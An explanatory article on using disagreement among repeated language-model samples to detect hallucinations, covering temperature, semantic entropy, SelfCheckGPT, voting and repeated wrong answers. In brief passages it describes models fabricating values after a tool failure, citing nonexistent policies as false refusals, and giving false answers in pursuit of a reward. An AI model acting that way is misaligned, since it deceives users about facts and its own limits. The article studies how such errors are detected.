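# Sample disagreement as an uncertainty signal for language models: when repeated answers reveal guessing and when they cannot

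## What repeated sampling is, and the kinds of response it returns

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Large ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes give false answers that read exactly like true ones. Researchers usually call these false answers hallucinations. One way to look for them is to ask the model the same question several times and compare the replies, which requires neither an encyclopaedia nor access to the model's inner workings. If the question has a single answer and the replies conflict, at least one of them must be wrong, and the model may be guessing. Each reply is called a sample, and disagreement, or scatter, is how much the samples differ in meaning.

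How much that comparison is worth depends on why the replies differ in the first place, and on what sort of replies they are.

### From a prompt to a reply

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

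pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a number that whoever runs the model can usually set. A procedure called the decoder picks one token and appends it to the text, then the model scores the whole vocabulary again for the next position.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial for non-specialists, works through a toy example in which a customer-support program has four possible next moves. Their scores stay fixed at 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, and only the temperature changes. The last column below, calculated here from the tutorial's figures, gives the chance that ten independent draws all land on the highest-scoring option.

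| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for details | Deny the request | Ten draws, all "look up" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | about 1 in 4 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | about 1 in 90 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | about 1 in 2,700 |

A decoder can always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. The randomness comes from a generator that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed under the same conditions gives the same draws, and a new seed can give a different reply. Small early differences can lead to larger ones later because each token depends on the ones before it. For example, a reply that opens with "Unfortunately" probably leads to a refusal, while one that opens with "He was born in" leads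 to a year.

Temperature changes how widely the decoder ranges over the distribution the model has produced. It does not change what the model knows, as *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) points out, but it does change how settled the model looks. With the same four scores, ten identical replies are unremarkable at temperature 0.5 and very unlikely at 2. A count of disagreements therefore means little without the temperature, which varies from study to study. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, drew ten samples per question at temperature 1, while *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) used fifteen at 0.5. Some newer models do not let users choose the temperature. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, reproduces an error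 message stating that the model accepts only the default of 1, and a post on another forum, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, reports a similar restriction for Anthropic's Claude.

Replies to the same prompt often differ on a shared server even at temperature 0, which in practice means greedy decoding and should make them identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) reports giving Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 distinct texts. The texts varied because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the total, and that order changed with the number of other requests the server was handling. Texts can differ in this way without disagreeing about anything a reader would care about. All 1,000 gave Feynman's date of birth as May 11,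 1918, and they first diverged at the 103rd token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

### Ten replies about a birth year

Feynman is famous, and his birthday appears often in the training text. Suppose instead that someone asks a model ten times for the birth year of Edmund Tarrow, an imaginary provincial organ builder whose baptismal record puts his birth in 1868. The model could return any of the four sets of replies below.

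| The ten replies | Scatter | Against the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1868, ten times | none | right |
| 1871, ten times | none | wrong |
| 1849, 1853, 1856, 1860, 1862, 1865, 1870, 1874, 1877, 1882 | as high as it can be | wrong every time |
| "I have no reliable date for him." "Which Edmund Tarrow do you mean?" "Let me check the parish register." "I am not allowed to give out dates of birth." And six more in this vein | high, in wording and in meaning | no year to compare |

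The first three have close parallels in real data. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) drew 30 samples per trivia question at temperature 1 from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model. The model answered "collar" all 30 times when asked which part of clothing, in white or blue, classifies workers. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, it answered "Caerleon" 29 times and gave the right answer, Blaenavon, once. When asked who wrote the 2013 novel *The Kill List*, it gave 22 different attributions, one of them correct (Frederick Forsyth), and replied "NO ANSWER" three times, so real samples can mix answers with non-answers.

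Larger and newer models also repeat their mistakes. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested frontier models on an official paper of the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The models chose the same option in all five samples on 92 to 97% of the questions, and the few errors were the same all five times. Those percentages would not carry over to the Tarrow example, because multiple choice leaves less room for answers to vary than an open question about a year. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), whose tests included finance-exam questions, found that about 5% of 23,170 observations of GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were highly consistent and wrong.

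Ten replies of 1868 and ten replies of 1871 have the same scatter, so scatter alone can't show which year is correct. That takes a reference answer, here the baptismal record. The ten samples in each set all come from one model, so they aren't independent. Huang (2026) makes the same point in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works: repeated sampling can expose disagreement, but agreement adds no independent evidence.

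### Answers, fabrications and stalls

The ten invented years and the ten evasions are also hard to tell apart by how much the answers in each set vary, although the difference is obvious to anyone who reads them.

A committed answer states a specific answer to the question, right or wrong. Every reply that names a year for Tarrow is one. A fabrication is a committed answer that is stated without a caveat and that neither the model's knowledge nor the prompt supports. "Knowledge" here means whatever the model retains from training that bears on the question. A lucky guess is therefore still a fabrication, even though a grader with the reference answer will mark it correct. We can't tell from the 30 replies whether the single "Frederick Forsyth" was a lucky guess or a trace of something the model learned.

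A stall is a response that withholds the answer. The model may decline, say it does not know, ask for details or promise to check. Research papers call most of these responses abstention, refusal or expressed uncertainty. A stall is honest if the reason it gives is true, meaning the model did lack what it needed, and false if the reason is untrue, for instance because the model cites a policy that doesn't exist.

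Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, built a test around this difference. A user asks for an account balance, the model calls a lookup tool, and the tool returns "#Zx!!" instead of the balance. If the model replies that the account service sent back an unreadable value, that is an honest stall. If it replies that it is unable to access account balances, that is a false stall, since the tool exists to do exactly that. Replying "The current balance is $4,182.30" is a fabrication, and so is passing on "#Zx!!" as though it were the balance. The researchers label a value given with a warning separately, as hedged. With a neutral prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash fabricated in 8.43% of cases and gave a false stall in another 1.74%.

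The graders in that study couldn't judge the reason for a stall from its wording alone; they had to see what the tool had returned and what it was built to do. Similarly, "I have no reliable date for him" is an honest answer about Tarrow if the model learned nothing about him and the prompt contains only the question, but it is false if the prompt also includes his biography.

The amount of scatter does not show whether a model is stalling or fabricating. Ten stalls can differ in meaning as much as ten invented years do. They can also be identical, as when a model cites the same invented privacy rule ten times. Fabrications can also agree when one plausible year has most of the probability, or when the temperature is low.

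### Inventions and learned mistakes

A model that answers 1871 ten times might be repeating an error from its training text, such as a misprint of Tarrow's year in a biographical dictionary. Its reply is then a wrong committed answer that reflects a false belief, in the thin sense in which a program can have one, so it doesn't meet the definition of fabrication. Farquhar and colleagues also set apart cases in which a model is consistently wrong because its training data contained a common misconception, and they say explicitly that their method does not address these cases.

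Invented answers have a different origin. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. The paper calls birthdays arbitrary facts: other people's birthdays contain no pattern that helps with this one, so a model that has not learned the date is left with a spread of plausible dates. From this, the paper derives a lower bound on errors. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

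Learned mistakes therefore tend to repeat across samples, while invented answers tend to vary. This tendency is the main reason to expect repeated sampling to be informative, but repetition can have either cause. A model that answers 1871 ten times may have learned it from the misprinted dictionary, or it may be guessing with a strong preference for that answer. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of the training text, which outsiders lack for most commercial models.

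### Two uses of "confabulation"

Some researchers prefer to call made-up answers confabulations, after the clinical term for false accounts that patients give to fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive. Two papers that share an author, Yarin Gal, give the word nearly opposite technical meanings.

Farquhar and colleagues define a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers correctly (KRAS G12C) and sometimes incorrectly (KRAS G12D) under identical instructions. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve the term "confabulation" for errors where no rephrasing of the question, change of instruction or decoding setting produces the right answer, and the model never expresses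 uncertainty. The sotorasib error doesn't meet this definition because the model sometimes answers correctly. It belongs to another class in their taxonomy, the "semantic illusion".

In Tarrow's case, ten replies of 1871 that persist through every rewording are a confabulation by Kim's definition but not by Farquhar's. A mixture of 1868 and other years contains confabulations by Farquhar's definition but none by Kim's. Ten different wrong years can meet both definitions, since Kim's requires the answers to stay wrong but not to stay the same. Because the two definitions can classify the same answers differently, the following sections avoid the word "confabulation". They use "fabrication" instead, and "self-consistent error" when a model gives the same wrong answer on every sample.

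### Reading an AUROC

Most studies of disagreement report their results as an AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". A detector gives each question a suspicion score, and the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model got wrong has a higher score than a randomly chosen question it got right, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

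Suppose someone asks a model for the birth years of five people, ten times each, and scores each person by the number of different replies. A grader then marks one reply per person against the reference answer. Farquhar and colleagues draw a separate reply for this at the low temperature of 0.1. Say the three wrong answers have scores of 10, 7 and 1, and the two right ones have scores of 1 and 3. Each of the six pairs of a wrong and a right answer earns one point if the wrong answer has the higher score and half a point if they tie. The wrong answers with scores of 10 and 7 earn four points. The wrong answer with a score of 1 is a self-consistent error, and it earns only half a point because it ties with one right answer and scores below the other. The AUROC is 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75. Farquhar and colleagues report an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy, a more refined measure of scatter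 over meanings, with 2023 models such as LLaMA 2.

If we add a sixth person, about whom the model stalls in ten different ways, that person scores 10. If the grader marks a stall as wrong because it doesn't match the reference answer, the AUROC rises to 6.5 out of 8, or 0.81, even though the detector is no better at catching invented years. If the grader accepts a stall as honest and groups it with the right answers, the AUROC falls to 5 out of 9, or 0.56.

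## Measuring disagreement: the methods and the argument behind them

Researchers have built many scores out of repeated samples. Almost all of these scores depend on three premises, whether or not their authors spell them out:

- A model that knows the answer gives it on nearly every sample.
- A model that does not know the answer spreads its samples over many answers.
- Every sample is an attempt to answer the question.

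If ten sampled answers about Edmund Tarrow's birth year conflict, the model probably doesn't know the year. If it knew the year and tried to state it each time, nearly all ten would match. This inference assumes that the model tried to state the year in every sample and that knowing it would make those attempts agree. It fails if either assumption is false. For example, a model with Tarrow's biography in its prompt could still give ten different excuses for not answering, and that disagreement wouldn't show ignorance.

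Inferring knowledge from agreement requires the further premise that a model's answers vary when it doesn't know. This must hold almost without exception, because a question on which the model repeats one guess looks exactly like a question it knows. The inference also depends on how much the model knows to begin with. In an invented example, a model's samples agree on 95% of the questions it knows and on 20% of those it doesn't. If it knows 80% of the questions, agreement means a 95% chance that it knows the answer. If it knows only 20% of them, agreement means a 54% chance. Disagreement means an 80% chance that it doesn't know the answer in the first case and a 98% chance in the second.

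### Taking a vote

The simplest way to use a set of samples is to count how often each answer appears. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) did this to improve a model's answers in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They gave PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, eight worked examples so it would write out its reasoning before its answer. They then drew 40 solutions to each problem, ignored the reasoning and kept the most frequent final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, accuracy rose from 56.5% with a single greedy solution to 74.4% with the most frequent of the 40 answers.

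In one example from Wang and colleagues, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must work out how far he rode between the stops. In its greedy solution, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. In one sampled solution it subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and in another it placed the second stop at mile 45. Both gave 25. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree in their final answer more often than incorrect ones do, which applies the premises about knowing and ignorance to arithmetic.

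If that is right, the size of the majority should also be informative. On GSM8K, the share of samples that agreed with the winning answer was highly correlated with accuracy, and the researchers suggest treating a low share as a sign of low confidence. They also tried weighting each vote by the model's probability for that solution. This gave 74.1% accuracy, no better than plain counting, because the model assigned similar probabilities to nearly all its solutions, right and wrong.

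Sampled solutions can agree on an answer without agreeing on the reasons for it. When asked whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous US city called Albany, the model correctly answered no in two sampled solutions, but one of them cited population figures that the researchers say are not exactly correct.

Voting also requires answers that a program can match, such as a number or a letter. Two paragraphs almost never match word for word, so free-text replies need another method for determining whether they agree.

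### SelfCheckGPT: checking one reply against the others

A biography makes dozens of claims, some of which may be true and others invented, so *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) scores each sentence separately. The model writes a main reply at temperature 0, then 20 more replies to the same prompt at temperature 1. A second program compares every sentence of the main reply with each of the 20. The replies should contain the same facts if the model has learned about the subject, but diverge and contradict one another if it is inventing.

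The researchers tried five ways of making the comparison, and two of them worked best. One uses a fairly small model trained for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. For sentence rᵢ and sample Sⁿ, the model produces a raw score for entailment, zₑ, and one for contradiction, z꜀. The method discards the "neither" option and turns the other two into a probability, then averages over the N samples:

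P(contradict | rᵢ, Sⁿ) = exp(z꜀) / (exp(zₑ) + exp(z꜀))

S_NLI(i) = (1/N) Σₙ P(contradict | rᵢ, Sⁿ)

The other method asks a language model whether the sample supports the sentence, yes or no. A yes counts as xᵢⁿ = 0, a no as 1 and anything else as 0.5:

S_Prompt(i) = (1/N) Σₙ xᵢⁿ

Both scores run from 0, for a sentence that all the samples back, to 1.

Suppose the main reply gives 1871 as Tarrow's birth year. Of the 20 samples, 4 give 1871, 13 give another year and 3 don't mention his birth. If the judge answers correctly each time, the prompt score is 16/20, or 0.8. The 3 samples that omit his birth count against the sentence as much as the 13 conflicting ones, because none of them supports it. A sample in which the model declined to write about Tarrow would also count against it. Omissions affect the contradiction score less predictably. That score excludes "neither", so the result depends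 on which of the two remaining options scores higher, even though both fit poorly.

To test these scores, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, nearly all of them people. They chose the subjects from the longest fifth of the articles in their source, so that none would be very obscure. Annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences and found major inaccuracies in 39.9%, minor ones in 33.1% and none in 27.0%.

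The study reports the area under the precision-recall curve, scaled to 100. This is roughly the average share of flags that are correct as the detector moves from flagging only the most suspect sentences to flagging all of them. Unlike with AUROC, the score for random flagging depends on how common errors are. Here 73% of sentences contain an error, so random flagging scores 73. The middle column below covers the harder task of finding major errors in passages that GPT-3 had not entirely invented.

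| What the detector uses | Any error | Major errors, harder task | Correlation with human passage scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flagging | 73.0 | 29.7 | – |
| GPT-3's probability for its least likely token | 87.5 | 35.9 | 57.8 |
| 20 samples, contradiction score | 92.5 | 45.2 | 74.1 |
| 20 samples, yes/no prompt | 93.4 | 53.2 | 78.3 |
| Opening paragraph of the Wikipedia article, yes/no prompt | 93.6 | 65.3 | 85.9 |

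The samples did better than GPT-3's own token probabilities throughout. The last row replaces the samples with an outside source. This made almost no difference for errors in general but added 12 points on the harder task, where one paragraph of reference text helped more than 20 further replies from the same model. The harder task is closer to what a reader of a mostly sound biography needs.

GPT-3 got nearly three-quarters of the sentences wrong, so the results may not carry over to a model that makes only occasional errors. Each label also applies to a whole sentence, which can contain both a true fact and a false one. The better score requires 38,160 calls to the judging model, 20 for each of the 1,908 sentences.

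### Semantic entropy, step by step

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) describes a four-step method that takes a question with a short answer and produces one number for the whole set of samples. Farquhar and colleagues refined the method in 2024.

1. Sampling. The model answers the question several times. In the 2024 study, the decoder ignored the least probable tokens at each position.

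2. Two-way entailment. One reply entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two replies mean the same if each entails the other. A judging program makes this decision with the question in view, because "Paris" on its own is not a statement, while "Paris" in reply to "What is the capital of France?" is.

3. Clustering. The program takes the replies in turn and compares each with one member of every existing cluster. A reply that matches joins that cluster, and one that matches nothing starts a new one.

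4. Entropy. If p is the share of samples in a cluster, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p

with the sum running over all the clusters.

Suppose that of ten replies about Tarrow, five give 1868, three give 1871 and two give 1874. These three clusters have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which contribute 0.347, 0.361 and 0.322 to the sum, so H = 1.03 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). If nine replies give 1868 and one gives 1871, the contributions are 0.095 and 0.230, and H = 0.33 nats.

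An entropy H is easier to interpret as e^H, the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy.

| Samples per cluster | H in nats | Equivalent number of equally likely answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| 5, 3, 2 | 1.03 | 2.8 |
| ten clusters of 1 | 2.30 | 10 |

The years themselves do not enter the formula, so H would be the same if the largest cluster held a wrong year.

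Clustering keeps the method from counting different wordings as different answers. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three answers, but 0.33 if the two versions of Paris share a cluster, the same as for the nine-to-one split above. The researchers checked their entailment program by labelling 300 generated answers by hand. Its judgments matched their labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, where the questions refer to a passage.

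The remaining errors can make consistent answers look scattered. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when BSkyB's digital service launched, and it answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put them in different clusters. The method then flagged the answer as a likely invention, though the samples did not conflict. A judge that is too lenient merges answers that do conflict.

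If the model's provider reveals token probabilities, the program can obtain p by adding up the probabilities of the replies in each cluster. Otherwise, it counts the replies in each cluster, as in the examples above. This variant is called discrete semantic entropy. The two variants performed similarly in the 2024 study, so the method also works on models that return only text.

### The results in Nature

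Farquhar and colleagues published their tests in *Nature* in June 2024. The questions came from five collections covering trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), biomedicine (BioASQ), real Google searches (NQ-Open) and elementary math word problems (SVAMP). Six openly available models from 2023 (three sizes of LLaMA 2, two of Falcon and one Mistral) answered each of 400 test questions per collection in a single sentence. GPT-4 graded each answer against the reference answer.

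The table shows the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and collection.

| Method | How it scores a question | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Entropy over the meanings of ten samples | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Shows the model its own answer, some alternatives and up to 20 marked examples, then reads off the probability it gives to "true" | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Entropy over wordings, without clustering | 0.691 |
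| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's internal state to predict whether its answer is correct | 0.687 |

Comparing meanings instead of wordings raised the score from 0.691 to 0.790. Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes. Two of the competing methods, P(True) and embedding regression, had the advantage of learning from questions with known correct answers, which semantic entropy lacked. Still, a detector that scores 0.79 ranks about one pair in five in the wrong order.

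The method is not meant to catch learned misconceptions, false answers a model gives in pursuit of a reward, or systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. All three can produce the same wrong answer every time. The grading recorded only that an answer was wrong, not why, so these errors still count against the method in the table. The paper therefore calls its figures a lower bound on how well the method detects arbitrary errors.

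SQuAD questions normally come with a passage that contains the answer, but the researchers left these passages out because the models made too few mistakes with them. This choice probably favoured the method, because removing the passages creates the kind of ignorance that semantic entropy is supposed to reveal. A collection of popular misconceptions would have been a harder test.

For longer text, the researchers tested biographies GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. Resampling whole sentences didn't work because one version would describe a person's family and the next a profession, so the versions differed without contradicting each other. Instead, the researchers had GPT-4 split the biographies into 150 claims and, for each claim, write six questions it might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. The researchers computed the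 entropy of those answers together with the original claim, and averaged it over the six questions to score the claim. Of the 150 claims, 45 were false, and this score detected them better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

GPT-4 also declined to answer many of the questions, which the smaller models had rarely done, so the researchers had to add a rule for those replies. The assumption that every sample is an attempt to answer had held well enough for LLaMA 2 but did not hold for GPT-4.

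### How far a few samples can be trusted

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of how often a model's replies would differ. Suppose all ten agree, and let d be the chance that another sample would differ from them. If the samples are independent, meaning that each uses fresh randomness, the chance of ten matching replies is at least (1 − d)¹⁰. Setting (1 − d)¹⁰ equal to 0.05 gives d = 0.26. So at 95% confidence, the chance of a different reply could still be as high as 26%.

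| Samples, all in agreement | Chance of a different reply they still allow, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

These limits concern only what the model would say next, not whether it is right.

Small samples make the entropy estimate too low on average. If a model has 20 equally likely answers, the true entropy is ln 20, or 3.00 nats, but ten samples can show at most ten answers, so the estimate can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30. Statisticians call the total probability of the answers that haven't appeared the missing mass. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured the effect on five open models with between 3.8 and 12 billion parameters. They found that the entropy computed by counting answers in ten samples was, on average, lower than a reference value based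 on 100 samples and the models' token probabilities.

Their correction comes from ecology, where biologists use the animals they have caught to estimate how many species they have missed. A standard estimate of the missing mass is the number of species caught exactly once, divided by the total number of animals caught. Applied to ten sampled answers, this gives zero for a split of 5, 3 and 2, 10% for a split of 9 and 1, and 100% if all ten differ. The usual formulas break down in that last case, so McCabe and colleagues switch to an estimate based on how strongly the answers entail one another.

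The bias is largest when the model gives many different answers. With Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, the correction cut the mean squared error from 1.79 to 0.69 on biomedical questions, some of which have up to 15 acceptable answers. On HotpotQA, whose questions come with supporting text, the error fell from 0.09 to 0.06.

This matters to anyone who needs the entropy itself, for example to set one threshold for studies that draw different numbers of samples. It matters less for ranking questions by how likely their answers are to be wrong, because an underestimate can leave the order intact, and AUROC depends only on the order. In the same experiments, two estimates of the number of meanings, including the corrected one, detected wrong answers better than all but one of the other methods that use only a model's text. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) has since proposed another estimator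 for small samples. It looks for a value of the missing mass that the formula for the expected missing mass returns unchanged. One version of it had the third-highest overall AUROC for detecting wrong answers among the methods compared.

A few samples work well for ranking. When Manakul and colleagues reduced their samples from 20 to 4, the correlation with human scores fell only from 78.3 to 76.5. Wang and colleagues say that 5 or 10 solutions capture most of the gain from voting, and Kuhn and colleagues say that fewer than 20 samples are often enough. These findings are consistent with the table of agreeing samples because a study averages over hundreds of questions, so chance variation on individual questions mostly cancels out. A person with a single question doesn't have the benefit of that averaging.

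Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, further reduce the number of samples needed by using a Bayesian estimator of the entropy. It starts from a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible distributions over meanings, and updates it after each sample. It also uses token probabilities. If the model gives the exact reply "It's Paris" a probability of 0.6, then the meaning "Paris" must have a probability of at least 0.6, because other wordings can only add to it. The estimator rules out every distribution that breaks this limit. Sampling continues until the entropy estimate is precise enough, so harder questions get more samples.

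On average, the estimator reached the same AUROC as the original method with 59% of the samples. Most of the benefit comes when there are very few samples. On TriviaQA with LLaMA 2, two samples per question gave an AUROC of 0.737, against 0.670 for simple counting. Five samples gave 0.763, against 0.734.

The estimator can work with even one sample. A single reply with a probability close to 1 leaves almost no probability for other answers, so the entropy must be near zero. The estimator requires token probabilities, which some providers don't reveal. It also needs a set of practice questions, 200 per collection in these tests, to estimate the expected number of meanings.

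### Taking the evidence away

The studies so far show that scatter and error are correlated. A stronger test of the argument is to vary the information given to the model and measure whether the scatter changes with it. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, van Buuren (2026) did this with gpt-4o-mini, using one question from each of 400 SQuAD passages. He supplied the whole passage, one of three shortened versions, or no passage. Each time, the model gave ten answers of one to three words at temperature 0.7.

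Entropy rose steadily as the passage got shorter. With the full passage, it was about 80% lower than for the same questions without any text. When the prompt included the passage, the model kept giving "Golden anniversary" as the theme of Super Bowl 50. Without it, the answers included "Celebration of greatness", "Legacy Game" and "Broncos vs. Panthers". Only the passage differed between the two conditions, so removing it caused the answers to vary.

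The share of samples giving the most common answer predicted accuracy less well than entropy did. In a subset of 148 questions that depended heavily on the passage, accuracy fell to 0.05 while the most common answer still averaged 52% of the samples. Van Buuren selected that subset partly by entropy, so the full set gives a fairer comparison. In the full set, with half the passage left, entropy explained only 24% of the variation in accuracy and the share of the most common answer only 19%.

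The experiment also shows that inferring knowledge from agreement is risky. Without the passage, the model gave consistent answers to 95 questions that it could answer correctly with the passage, but 41 of those answers were wrong. For example, it expanded AFC as "Asian Football Confederation" when the passage was about American football.

Exact matching of short answers may have inflated the entropy a little, because it counts two names for the same thing as different answers. Shortening a passage from the end also leaves the answer in the text whenever it appears early in the passage.

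*When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four commercial models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model answered 130 prompts five times at temperature 0.7, and the majority answer counted as its reply.

| The five samples | Cases | Majority answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All agree | 421 | 40 (9.5%) |
| Any disagreement | 99 | 61 (61.6%) |

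The error rate was more than six times as high when a single sample dissented as when all the samples agreed. But 40 of the 101 errors occurred with full agreement, so no measure of disagreement could have detected them.

The AUROC ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also varied widely by task, from 0.66 on multiple-choice questions and 0.68 on word problems to 0.96 on instructions such as listing three colours in a set format. The 0.96 overstates how well the method works, because for those prompts the program recorded only whether each reply followed the instruction. It therefore measured disagreement between passes and failures, which required grading each reply first.

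*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) tested models small enough to run on a laptop, with 360 million to 1 billion parameters. Each model answered every question five times at temperature 0.7. If the entropy of the five answers was above a threshold, the program passed the question to a larger model. For example, Qwen2.5-0.5B answered one multiple-choice question with D, A, B, D and C, and the larger model then correctly chose B. With the best pairing of models, accuracy on two sets of school science questions rose from 15% to 65%.

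Those gains are less conclusive than they look. Each figure is based on only 20 to 50 questions, and the larger model would have improved the results on many of them no matter how the program chose them. The study doesn't compare these results with sending the same number of randomly chosen questions to the larger model.

Mudgal also reports that the small models' token probabilities were useless for detecting wrong answers, because they were above 0.999 for right and wrong answers alike. Such high probabilities are hard to reconcile with the scatter in the sampled answers. A model that gives "D" a probability of 0.999 should almost never produce D, A, B, D and C in five draws from the same prompt, so the probabilities and the samples may come from different settings. The scatter is easier to trust because anyone can see it in the replies.

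One of the small models, Gemma3-1B, gave consistent answers even when they were wrong. Its entropy stayed near zero on all five question sets, so there was almost nothing to trigger a handover. Its accuracy stayed the same on three sets and fell by 5 and 10 points on the other two.

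## Wrong answers that the model repeats

Sample disagreement can reveal guessing only when a model's guesses vary. Gemma3-1B routinely repeated the same guess, and other models sometimes do too. How much this matters depends on how many of a model's errors repeat. It also helps to understand why a model repeats one wrong answer instead of giving different ones.

### How detectors do on repeated errors

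In *Too Consistent to Detect*, a model answers each question once at temperature 0 and then fifteen more times at temperature 0.5. A wrong first answer is a self-consistent error if all fifteen samples have the same meaning as it, according to a two-way entailment check, and an inconsistent error if any sample differs. The label depends partly on luck, because a model with a 5% chance of departing from its first answer on each draw still has a 46% chance of producing fifteen matching samples.

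The researchers then built two test sets for each model and question collection. The errors in one set were all self-consistent, and those in the other were all inconsistent. Both sets had equal numbers of errors and of right answers, and the researchers left out refusals. The table shows the AUROC of semantic entropy on SciQ, a collection of science questions, and on TriviaQA.

| Model | SciQ, varying errors | SciQ, repeated errors | TriviaQA, varying errors | TriviaQA, repeated errors |
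|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.45 |

Most of this drop follows from how repeated errors are defined. A repeated error has an entropy at or near zero, so it can do little better than tie with a right answer. If every repeated error had an entropy of exactly zero, the AUROC would be half the share of right answers with zero entropy. On that assumption, a score of 0.46 means that about 92% of the right answers also had zero entropy. The assumption is only roughly true, because it caps the AUROC at 0.5 and the scores of 0.52 and 0.54 are above that.

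Detectors that don't compare samples also did worse on repeated errors. Their results are more informative, because the definition of a repeated error doesn't guarantee the drop. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, the AUROC of the answer's average token log-probability dropped from 0.82 on varying errors to 0.63 on repeated ones. P(True), which asks the model whether its own answer is correct, dropped from 0.76 to 0.63. Repeated errors therefore tend to be harder to tell from correct answers by these signals too, though both did better than chance. A classifier trained on the model's internal states did best, at 0.79, and adding the internal states of a second model improved it further.

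### Fewer errors, but more of them repeated

*Too Consistent to Detect* also counts self-consistent and inconsistent errors in five sizes of Qwen2.5 (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four of Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion). On SciQ, the larger models made fewer errors overall because they made far fewer inconsistent ones. They made about as many self-consistent errors as the smaller models, or slightly more, so these were a larger share of their errors.

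In an invented example, an earlier model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and repeats 40% of those errors, while a later model gets 50 wrong and repeats 80%. Both models repeat all their right answers.

| Per 1,000 questions | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 50 |
| Wrong answers that vary | 120 | 10 |
| Wrong answers that repeat | 80 | 40 |
| Most errors that disagreement can expose | 60% | 20% |
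| Answers on which all samples agree | 880 | 990 |
| Share of those that are wrong | 9.1% | 4.0% |
| AUROC of disagreement | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Disagreement is a much worse error detector for the later model, as the fall in AUROC shows. Yet agreement is more trustworthy, because the later model is more accurate: an answer on which its samples agree is less than half as likely to be wrong as one on which the earlier model's samples agree. Disagreement no longer identifies the errors that remain.

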